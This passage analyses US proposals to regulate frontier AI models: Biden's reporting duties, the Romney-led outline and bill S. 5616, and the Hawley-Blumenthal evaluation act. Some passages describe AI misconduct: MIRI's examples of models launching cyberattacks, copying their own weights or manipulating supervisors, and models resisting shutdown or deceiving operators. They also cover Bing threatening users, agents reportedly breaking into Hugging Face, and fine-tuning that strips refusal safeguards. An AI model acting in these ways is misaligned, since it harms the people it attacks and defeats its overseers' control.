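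Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the president secure military supplies. The act lets the president require anyone to provide the reports and records he needs to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department explained how this applied to AI in a rule it proposed in September, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

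In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, Mehra (2025) accepts that this clause is the plausible source of the reporting duty but argues that the order stretches the act beyond its text and history. Presidents have mostly used the act to obtain physical goods, such as ventilators during the pandemic. She also objects that Biden treated AI as a speculative future threat and gave reasons with little connection to defense, such as discrimination and the labeling of AI-generated content.

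This objection is more persuasive against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. The clause explicitly covers information, and whether the military can rely on a model is a question about defense supply. The connection is weaker for tests of whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons, though the department argued that these results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger. Even on the department's reading, the act only let the government ask questions. None of the powers Mehra describes would let a president block the release of a finished model, so a license would almost certainly have needed a new law.

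### One survey and an unfinished rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on January 26, 2024 that the administration was preparing to use the act to make companies disclose their largest models and safety tests, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Her department issued a mandatory survey the same day. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. Because the survey was so new, the White House was probably referring to the requirement to report rather than to information it had already received.

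In the proposed rule, the department says it collected information through the survey, and it excuses companies that had submitted complete answers from reporting the same activity again. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that ran the survey, calls it a "pilot survey". The act generally prohibits publishing such answers, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

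The rule would have replaced this single survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have notified the bureau by email of any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, with answers due within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Companies would not have needed the bureau's approval to proceed with a training run or cluster.

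Larkspur, a hypothetical company planning to start training on March 1, would have had to list the run in its October 15 notice if it had chosen the date by then. If it decided in late January, its next notice would not have been due until April 15, six weeks after training began. The rule would therefore have given the government advance notice of most large runs, but not necessarily all.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on reporting. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Annual reports would have saved a little staff time for companies that could afford it, but Larkspur could have decided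 on a run, finished it and released the model before its next report. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the research institute IAPS asked for a voluntary way for individual employees and outsiders to report as well. This would have addressed a different weakness, the bureau's dependence on each company's own account.

The department also proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report when foreign customers used their hardware to train the most powerful models. The executive order based this duty on a separate emergency-powers law.

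The department had not finished the reporting rule when Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). AGORA (2024), a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in a copy from November 2024. Another order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The quarterly reports never began, and the department is known to have collected information from developers under the duty only once, in the January 2024 survey.

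The voluntary arrangement in Trump's June 2026 order gives the government 30 days to examine new models before developers share them with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier outline reportedly suggested 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

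### The senators' request for a permanent law

On April 16, 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, Romney (a Utah Republican), Jack Reed (a Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Republican) and Angus King (an independent) wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In the letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024), they describe the order's reporting requirements and say that Congress should consider "a permanent framework to mitigate extreme risks". They attached a two-page outline that, like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, had no legal text. KSL, a Utah news outlet, noted in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* that the outline contained "few specifics".

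The senators limited their proposal to the dangers of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that AI might also spread disinformation, enable fraud or eliminate jobs, but left those problems to other proposals. They also limited the proposal to future models. The press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes frontier models as "still yet to be developed".

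The senators' evidence was also mostly about future risks. They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who testified that a small group working in secret with sufficiently powerful AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. They cited several studies in which existing models gave worrying help with biology or chemistry, but conceded that a determined person could already find much of this information online. They were more worried about a single tool that gathers the information and explains it to people without expertise. This is a reasonable argument for watching the next models closely, but it is weaker evidence that any particular future model will be dangerous enough to withhold, which may be why they wanted each model evaluated before release.

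They also cite September 2023 testimony that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to such dangers. A statute could grant that authority, and a new president could not revoke it by executive order.

### Duties on hardware, training and release

The first duty would fall on companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI. They would report large purchases or usage to an oversight body and check who their customers were, especially the foreign ones. The senators suggested using the same reporting threshold as Biden's order. But under the order, the owner of a cluster reported its own hardware, and the proposed rule for cloud companies covered only foreign customers. The senators wanted sellers to report on American customers as well.

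These reports would let the oversight body check what developers told it. If a cloud company reported that Larkspur had rented an enormous cluster and Larkspur had filed nothing, the body would know to ask Larkspur about it. A developer that trained on hardware it already owned might not appear in the reports, because there would be no new sale or rental to report. The senators do not propose a power to block a sale.

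Under the second duty, developers would notify the oversight body when developing a frontier model and before starting any training run. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four dangers and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early. The outline says developers "could" have to report on how they were doing this, which is less definite than the other requirements. It sets no minimum notice period, so Larkspur might comply by sending an email on February 28 and starting the run the next morning. Because developers would only have to give notice, the oversight body could not refuse permission.

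Before releasing the model, however, a developer would have to submit it for evaluation and "obtain a license." The outline sets no deadline for a decision, so a slow oversight body could hold up Larkspur's release indefinitely.

The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four dangers, so the oversight body could not refuse a license because a model was biased or might put people out of work. But it would judge the model itself, not only the company's programs as in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

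The license would also set how widely the developer could share the model. The oversight body might allow open-source release of a low-risk model but limit a riskier one to vetted customers or restricted public use. This addresses published weights, which Blumenthal and Hawley had not mentioned. The body would have good reason to start with a narrow license, because it could widen the license later but could not undo an open-source release.

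Brad Smith had suggested much the same combination in September 2023. The outline requires a license to release a particular model, and it is clearer about what the license covers than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework is.

### Why permission waits until release

The senators do not explain why they require only notice before training, but there are good reasons for it, mainly that an agency has little to evaluate at that stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, points out in its comments on the framework that nobody can know what a model will be able to do until after its training. A license to train would have to depend on the developer's plans and security, and an agency that was unsure might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

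A developer waiting for permission to train may also have to pay for idle hardware, and the senators wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign adversaries without shutting out new entrants. Requiring only notice avoids the expense of waiting and gives the oversight body time to find the right experts and prepare its tests.

The third reason is that the senators were worried about terrorists and hostile states misusing AI. Most of these actors would have their first opportunity when a developer releases a model. A license required at that point controls who gets access, but it does much less if someone gets access earlier.

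Suppose Larkspur finishes training on June 30 and thieves copy the weights on July 20, while the company is preparing its license application. The license requirement does not affect the thieves, so the only protection comes from the requirements at the development stage. The safeguards Larkspur has built into the model may not last. MIRI warns that further training can quickly and cheaply undo the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can do this, so protection depends almost entirely on whether Larkspur's cybersecurity was good enough to prevent the theft.

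The oversight body would know from Larkspur's notice that the model existed, and it might have a report on Larkspur's security. But the outline does not propose inspections before training or a power to stop a run when security is poor. It is also unclear whether the body could refuse a license over poor security, because its evaluation would "only" consider safeguards against the four dangers. A model could refuse every dangerous request even if its weights were stored on a badly protected server. A bill could have made good security a condition of the license, but that would still have come after the weights existed. An inspection before training would have protected better against theft, without requiring the body to guess what the model could do.

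Misuse by an employee is harder to prevent. Suppose a Larkspur engineer uses the unreleased model in July to find flaws in a hospital's software and break in. The engineer is allowed to use the model, so security standards meant to prevent leaks and theft may not help. The required safeguards might make the model refuse, unless staff also have a version without them for testing. Larkspur still would not need a license until it released the model, and if it kept the model for its own use permanently, it might never need one, even if the model was more dangerous than anything on the market.

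Anderljung and colleagues had already raised the internal use and theft of models as reasons to consider licensing development. These risks support some government control before release, but they do not show that every training run needs a license. Congress could instead give the oversight body a right to inspect developers' security and require developers to test their models before using them internally.

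### Four options for the oversight body

The senators left open who would receive the reports and issue the licenses. They gave Congress four options:

- A new interagency body, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It would coordinate specialists from different agencies.
- The Department of Commerce, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security.
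- The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has experience with high-performance computing and classified information.
- A new agency, because the dangers of frontier models do not fit neatly within the responsibilities of any existing one.

Under all four options, the senators wanted the staff to include AI scientists and engineers as well as experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend these security experts. The body would also study new risks and report them to Congress so that the requirements could change with the technology.

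### MIRI's case for including loss of control

The senators asked for comments by May 17, 2024, and MIRI responded that day. MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but wanted a broader scope. Its short summary, *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), explains that an AI system could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well, which MIRI calls risk from "model autonomy". Examples include a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer, or manipulates the people supervising it.

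MIRI argued that developers do not understand their models well enough to predict how they will behave in new situations. It cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 even though Microsoft had not intended or expected it to. The harm was minor, and the example is much better evidence of unpredictability than of a danger of losing control. MIRI also cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already included autonomy risks in their safety policies and voluntarily committed to test for them.

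Biden's executive order had also gone further than the senators on this point. It asked for test results on self-replication. According to the proposed Commerce rule, the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also gave evading human control as an example of a serious risk. MIRI was therefore asking for an evaluation of something the government had already told companies to report.

The change would have affected the framework's timing as well as its scope. If a model can cause harm without a malicious user, the danger may begin during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations during development as well as before release, though it did not ask for a license to train. It also wanted security measures to prevent models from escaping or being stolen, and it recommended audits by the oversight body or another outside organization because AI companies should not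 be "grading their own homework".

The main difficulty is that nobody knew how to do these evaluations reliably. According to MIRI, to test for misuse, experts can identify the most dangerous actions and then check whether the model helps someone carry them out. A test for autonomy has to cover everything the model might be able to do, and MIRI thought this would probably need significant new research. An agency could require developers to run the best available tests and report the results, as Biden's order had done for self-replication. It would be harder to justify denying a license to models that fail, or granting one to models that pass, since a model could pass because the test had missed something. Tests for misuse have the same problem, though less severely, and the senators had been willing to base a license on those.

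## Review by a Commerce Department office in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

In December 2024 the four senators turned their outline into a bill, dropping its two main requirements that developers notify the government before training a model and get a license to release one. Under the bill, a new office in the Commerce Department could instead review a finished model and prohibit its release.

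Romney introduced the bill, S. 5616, on December 19, eight months after the outline, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Unlike the two Senate frameworks, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) has full legal text, so readers can work out what a developer could lawfully do at each step.

### The new office

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would appoint its head, an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, with the Senate's consent. The under secretary would need expertise in national security but not necessarily in AI, so most of the technical knowledge might have to come from the staff.

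The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay, which would make it easier to compete with AI companies for staff. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe describes "a team of 50 technical experts", but the limit of 50 applies only to these special hires. The bill sets no size for the office as a whole.

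The outline had listed four options for the oversight body. The bill places it in the Commerce Department but keeps part of the interagency option. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill also authorizes $50 million, which Congress would have to provide in a separate spending law.

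The under secretary would have one year from enactment to issue safety standards, design the test for new models and write the regulations. That year would start before the office existed, so a slow Senate confirmation could use up much of it. A model released before the test was ready would probably not be reviewed.

### Chip sellers and data centers

Cloud companies and sellers of export-controlled chips would have to check their foreign customers. They would record each customer's name, internet address and real owners, and where the customer would use the product. They would also identify and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

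This is narrower than the outline, which would have had sellers report large purchases and usage by Americans too. Under the bill, a cloud company would not have to check or report Larkspur, the hypothetical American developer.

The bill would also require owners of very large data centers to report each facility's location and the owner's name, but not who was renting the hardware or for what purpose. If Larkspur trained its model in a rented facility, the office might know the facility existed without knowing about the training.

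The threshold for these reports is also high. They cover only data centers that can perform 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach the 10^26 operations of a covered model in less than 12 days. A data center that sustained a tenth of that speed could perform that many operations in the four months Larkspur has planned, and its owner would probably not have to report it.

### Training without notice

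Developers would have to follow two sets of standards while building a model. The first, from the under secretary, would cover red-teaming and other ways to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, starting with the selection of training data. The second, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would protect the model's weights and other sensitive information from theft. Developers would also have to report how they were implementing both.

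The bill is stronger here than the outline, which only suggested that developers "could" have to report on their safeguards and security. The office could also set up ways to verify a developer's cybersecurity. If it used that power early enough, it might find a weakness in Larkspur's systems before thieves did.

But nothing in the bill requires Larkspur to tell the office that it is about to start training. The Commerce Department could perhaps have restored the notice by regulation, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" and the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines for developers' duties. A rule requiring a security report before training would have had much the same effect as a notice. The Secretary would have had to choose to issue it, though, and a later Secretary could have repealed it.

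Such a rule would also have been open to challenge, because the bill covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", and a model in training usually has no users. Taken literally, this condition would make even the test before release pointless, so a court would probably look for another reading. But developers could still use it to argue against every duty that applies during training.

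Without such a rule, Larkspur could start on March 1 and not contact the office about the model until July 1, when the model was ready for release. The office would lose four months of preparation, and it might never hear about a model that Larkspur kept for internal use.

### A test the developer runs itself

Before release, the developer would run a test designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test." The Commerce office would grade the results with a standard rubric to decide whether the model had sufficient safeguards.

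The test would measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. The office would first set a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered model. Suppose that without such a model, 5 out of 100 volunteers can complete a harmless exercise resembling part of making a pathogen, and that 20 out of 100 can do it with Larkspur's model. The rubric would have to specify whether that increase of 15 percentage points is too much, since the bill gives no figure.

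The definition addresses a problem the senators had conceded in April, that much of the dangerous information is already online. A model that only repeats what people can easily find would add little to the baseline. The definition also prevents Larkspur from defending its model on the grounds that a rival's covered model gives the same help, because the baseline excludes all covered models. But the baseline does not exclude smaller models, so it would rise as they improve, and a new frontier model could look safer without being less dangerous.

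The office could ask Larkspur for any additional materials it needed, but the bill does not explicitly give it access to the model or require it to repeat the test. A developer could run the test badly or under favorable conditions, and the office might not notice from the results alone. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie writes that the office would "evaluate and test" models, but under the bill's procedure the developer does the testing.

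MacKenzie overstates how well the bill would guard against misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on goals their developers did not intend. The under secretary could require the test to cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but no others. The test might catch a misaligned model that wrote malware, but the office could not demand a test of whether a model resists being shut down. In May, MIRI had asked the senators to include such risks. For these, the bill offers at most a study of unforeseen risks, with the first report due three years after enactment.

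### What happens after 90 days

After the office received Larkspur's notice, the under secretary could decide whether to review the model. Any review would have to end within 90 days of the office "accepting" the notice. The bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice and no grounds for refusing one, so a busy office could gain time by delaying acceptance.

If the office accepts the notice on July 1 and opens a review, it has until September 28 to finish and another five days to tell Larkspur the result. If the under secretary finds that the model poses risks to national security that have not been sufficiently mitigated, she may prohibit its deployment and must explain why.

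Larkspur planned to release the model on September 1, during the review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, but the 90 days are a deadline for the office, and the bill does not expressly require developers to wait. In effect, it forbids anyone to deploy a model that the under secretary "has prohibited", so Larkspur could apparently release its model until the under secretary prohibited it. The Commerce Department could probably have imposed a waiting period by regulation. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would impose one by statute, requiring developers to give the government access at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

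The lack of a waiting period matters most for published weights. If the office prohibits the model on September 20, Larkspur would probably have to stop selling access, because providing access counts as deployment. But the prohibition would come too late to stop the release of any weights Larkspur had published on September 1.

Now suppose Larkspur waits for the review, and September 28 passes without a decision. The bill has no rule for this case. Larkspur could release the model on September 29 because only a prohibition makes deployment unlawful, though the bill does not treat the model as approved. Under the outline, Larkspur would have had to wait for its license even if the office took a year, but the bill replaced the license with a power to object.

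Releasing the model would still be risky, because the under secretary's five days to announce a prohibition would start when the review actually ended, even if it ended late. If the office finished on November 15, it could prohibit the model on November 18 and argue that it had met the conditions. Larkspur would object that the review should have ended in September, but it might lose, because courts have often let agencies act after a deadline when Congress did not provide a consequence for missing it. A cautious company might hold back its model until it got an answer, and a late review would then delay the release as much as a late license would.

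American chemicals law before 2016 also let a company go ahead if the agency had not acted, but the company had to wait 90 days first. The AI bill was weaker on this point than that law, which Congress had already replaced because it did not regulate chemicals strictly enough.

If the office prohibited the release, Larkspur could improve its safeguards and request another review, which the office would have to prioritize and conduct within 90 days. Larkspur could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Unlike in the first review, a missed deadline would presumably leave the model prohibited, so Larkspur would need a favorable decision before releasing it, as it would under licensing.

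A person who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations, including failing to test a model or notify the office, could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the law. Because a first review begins with the developer's notice, a company that expected a prohibition could avoid one, and the risk of prison, by never sending the notice. It would still risk a court order and fines of up to $365 million a year, which would deter most companies but perhaps not the richest.

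### The outline and the bill compared

| Subject | April 2024 outline | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Chip sellers and cloud companies | Report large purchases or usage; vet all customers, especially foreign ones | Check foreign customers and report risky ones |
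| Data center owners | No separate duty | Report location and owner of the largest facilities |
| Start of training | Notify the oversight body first | No notice |
| Safeguards and cybersecurity | Compulsory; reports possible | Compulsory, with reports |
| Evaluation before release | The developer undergoes an evaluation | The developer runs the office's test and submits the results |
| Release | License | No license; the office may prohibit deployment |
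| Limits on who gets access | Different licenses for different levels of risk | None |
| Time for a decision | No limit | 90 days, plus five to announce the result |
| Appeal | None mentioned | Second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Penalties | None mentioned | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |

The word "license" does not appear in the bill. The bill also drops the distinction between kinds of license, which matters almost as much. Under the framework from the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), a riskier model could still go to vetted customers, but the bill has no such option. If Larkspur's model were safe enough for a few hospitals but too dangerous to publish, the office would have to prohibit it or let Larkspur choose how to release it. By contrast, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, to which the sponsors compared the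 review, can clear a deal on conditions.

Under the bill, the office can first review a model only after the developer notifies it, and it has no power to recall a model. If users found a dangerous ability a year after release, the office would have no clear way to withdraw the model, whereas an office with licensing power could revoke a license in response to new information.

The bill has advantages for developers over the outline. They would know roughly how long a review should take and get reasons for a prohibition, and an understaffed office could not keep a model off the market just by failing to reply.

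### Support and expiry

The sponsors did not publicly explain why they had given up licensing. In the announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, Moran said they had received feedback from the tech industry, government and others, but did not say who had asked for which change. King praised the bill's "critical guidelines for federal oversight of AI technology" in his office's release, *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024). In April, in the release from Senator Jack Reed's office, he had used the same phrase about the outline, which still included licensing.

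The bill does not contain the "presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment" described in the sponsors' summary. The phrase fairly describes the default, since a developer may deploy a model unless the office objects, but no provision requires the under secretary to resolve doubts in the developer's favor. A judge deciding a close case would have only the bill's text to apply, and the test there is whether the risks are sufficiently mitigated.

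Green-Lowe counted the presumption and the 90-day limit among the bill's business-friendly features. He said the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." The review would do little to slow a company that released its model in the meantime, but the office might then act too late to prevent harm. Waiting would give the office time to act but delay the release by three months in a fast-moving market. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on the existential risks of AI that his group had seen, and hoped it would lead to action in the next Congress.

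No detailed criticism of the bill seems to have been published, perhaps because the sponsors introduced it only 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. Carson said that Congress could not put off addressing AI risk until the last minute, but Green-Lowe acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. Romney hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion" with the incoming administration.

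The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it. The bill's page on Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, lists no later action. The bill expired on January 3, 2025, the same day Romney left the Senate, having not run for reelection.

His four cosponsors stayed in the Senate. Moran was especially well placed to reintroduce the bill because he belonged to the majority party and, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025) records, sat on the committee that had received it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, would have decided whether a new version got a hearing. There is no sign that any of the four had reintroduced the bill by early December 2026.

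## Compulsory testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two years after publishing their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, S. 2938, September 29, 2025). The bill would require developers of the most capable models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, but it would not create a register or a license. The department would test models for up to seven years and advise Congress on permanent rules, including licensing.

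### Taking part as a condition of release

The bill covers AI systems trained using more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to "participate in the program" and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever materials the program needs, which could include the model's weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Romney's bill capped fines at that amount.

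The bill does not define participation, and it sets no standard that a model must pass. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, hands over its model and everything else the department requests. Testers then find that the model can break into hospital networks, and they send Larkspur a report. Larkspur can still release the model because it has participated and met every request. The department could recommend safeguards or warn Congress, but unlike the Commerce Department office in Romney's bill, it could not prohibit the release.

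If the department never asked for anything, Larkspur could also release on schedule. The outcome would be less clear if the department had started testing but not finished by September 1. The bill contains no deadline for the tests and no explicit requirement that developers wait for the results. Larkspur could argue that it was participating, and the department could reply that releasing a model before its evaluation is finished is not participation. The department could also keep sending requests, since a developer that leaves one unanswered is out of compliance. Requests are limited to materials "necessary to carry out the program", but few companies would want to contest one and risk a penalty of $1 million a day. The department might therefore be able to delay a release, though it would have no formal veto.

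### Seven years of tests and a plan for Congress

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its staff would run classified tests, including red-teaming by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. The staff would try to estimate how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which covers weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI systems that deceive their operators. The term also covers loss of control, which MIRI had asked Romney's group to include.

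Some of the definitions are very broad. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French. This breadth matters less than it would in a law that banned models for such behavior, because the definition only guides what the department studies. Another listed incident is a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Laboratory tests can show which tasks a model performs well, but its effect on jobs also depends on how many employers adopt it and what they use it for.

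Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the program took the full 90 days to set up, nine months would remain for testing. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Read literally, the bill requires the Secretary to recommend some form of licensing even if the test results suggest that none is needed. The plan would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any organizational or funding changes that permanent oversight might need, such as a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

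The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duty to take part and the bar on deployment have no separate expiry date, but they would have little effect after the program ended.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. Without the money and special hires that Romney's bill authorized, the Energy Department would have to take staff and computing time from its other work. A shortage of evaluators would make the tests slower or less thorough.

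### What replaced the body, the register and the license

The bill would give the Energy Department the role that the framework proposed for an independent oversight body. The president can dismiss the energy secretary, and the bill contains no conflict-of-interest rules like those the framework proposed. The bill gives no reason for choosing the department, but the department's national laboratories and experience with classified information, which Romney's group noted, would be more useful for testing dangerous models than for keeping a register.

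Developers would supply information about their models when the department requested it, rather than registering it. The framework had also proposed a public database of models and incidents, but the bill would not require the department to publish anything. Developers would receive reports on their own models, and Congress would receive the plan.

The bill replaces the framework's license with a duty to take part in testing. Developers would not have to maintain the four programs that the framework required for a license. The bill also drops the framework's coverage of high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

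The bill keeps the license and the new body only as subjects for the Secretary's plan. Testing would come first and permanent rules later, which partly answers CSET's objection that licensing should wait until the government had defined the problems. The bill also leaves the main decisions to Congress. Even a new definition of the covered systems would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Hawley (2026) wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, an essay republished by his office, that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". The bill fits that view because the experts would test and advise but could not make the rules.

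### Whether taking part amounts to registration

The duty is legally closer to registration than to licensing, because a developer that cooperates does not need approval. Chemical Facility Security News calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it combines a duty to supply information with a penalty, and predicts that active regulation would follow. That is plausible, since the Secretary would have to propose such regulation, but Congress would need to pass another law first.

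The bill does not create a list that developers must join by filing specified information, which is the central feature of registration. Supporters have often described it as if it did something similar. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, developers would have to submit product information before deploying their technology. The bill's text would require this only if the Secretary asked for the information.

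The department would therefore need to know whom to ask. It would know about OpenAI, but it might not have heard of a new company training its first very large model. That company would arguably be violating the duty to participate, though the bill does not explain how or when a developer joins the program. A register would require the company to identify itself by a fixed date, and failing to do so would be a clear violation.

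A register would also give the department the same facts about every developer, making developers easier to compare. If developers had to keep their filings current, officials would know whom to call if a model were stolen. Running a register takes far fewer specialists than testing does, and developers could file before training, when there is no model to test yet.

The advantage of testing is that it provides a check on the developer's own account. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have recorded a model's known capabilities, but a developer may have missed a dangerous one or played it down. The department could discover such a capability by testing the model. It would probably keep a list of participants anyway, so adding a short compulsory filing to the bill would create little extra work.

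### The sponsors' case and the objections

The senators argued that Congress needed better evidence. Before introducing the bill, Hawley said in remarks quoted in The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech’s Copyright Theft* (2025) that the government should inspect all frontier systems to understand what companies planned to build and deploy. When he introduced it, he said in a press statement reported by FedScoop that testing would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed about potential risks. Because much of the testing would be classified, the bill would inform Congress much more than the public.

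Brad Carson of ARI argued that if developers are right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about federal oversight. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own views, supported the bill for similar reasons. The author thought the bill would build the government's technical ability to assess models and set a precedent for compulsory evaluation.

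Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The article itself describes the program as one of "testing and approval". The bill requires no approval, so the objection misstates the department's formal power. It is stronger as a warning about delay, because the department could hold up a release with repeated requests or an unfinished test. Congress could address this by setting a deadline for the tests and stating that a developer may release its model after that date.

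Reason also objected that developers would have to spend time and money on compliance that they could otherwise use to maintain America's lead in AI. This burden is real, but it would fall only on developers whose training runs exceed the threshold, and the delay could easily hurt them more than the paperwork.

The bill mentions "potential nationalization" only among the options that the department would develop for managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The department could not take over a company on the basis of such a proposal, contrary to the claim in Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) that it could nationalize a developer's technology if it thought certain dangers were probable enough. Investors might still worry that Congress would adopt the proposal.

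The MIRI article called for the bill to go further. Developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, and the article argued that superintelligence would be dangerous even before its developer released it. The bill is slightly better on this point than the criticism suggests because, like Romney's bill, it counts anyone preparing a training run as a developer. The department could therefore probably request information about a model still in training, but it would first have to learn of the training. The article also recommended that the Secretary's plan cover how the United States could gain assurance about superintelligence projects abroad, since the bill monitors only developers within American reach.

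### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. A year later, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, they wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as by running code and using websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter on September 15 and linked to the text of S. 2938, so the senators were asking for a vote on their 2025 bill rather than a new one. They wrote that the incidents had removed any doubt about what agents could do to computer infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

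The best-known incident was in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. It is strong evidence that agents can cause damage, but it also shows the gap MIRI's author had identified. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI said that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible. Under the bill, deployment means providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the bar on deployment would not have applied while OpenAI used the model only internally. The department could have asked to test the model if it was above the threshold and the department knew it existed.

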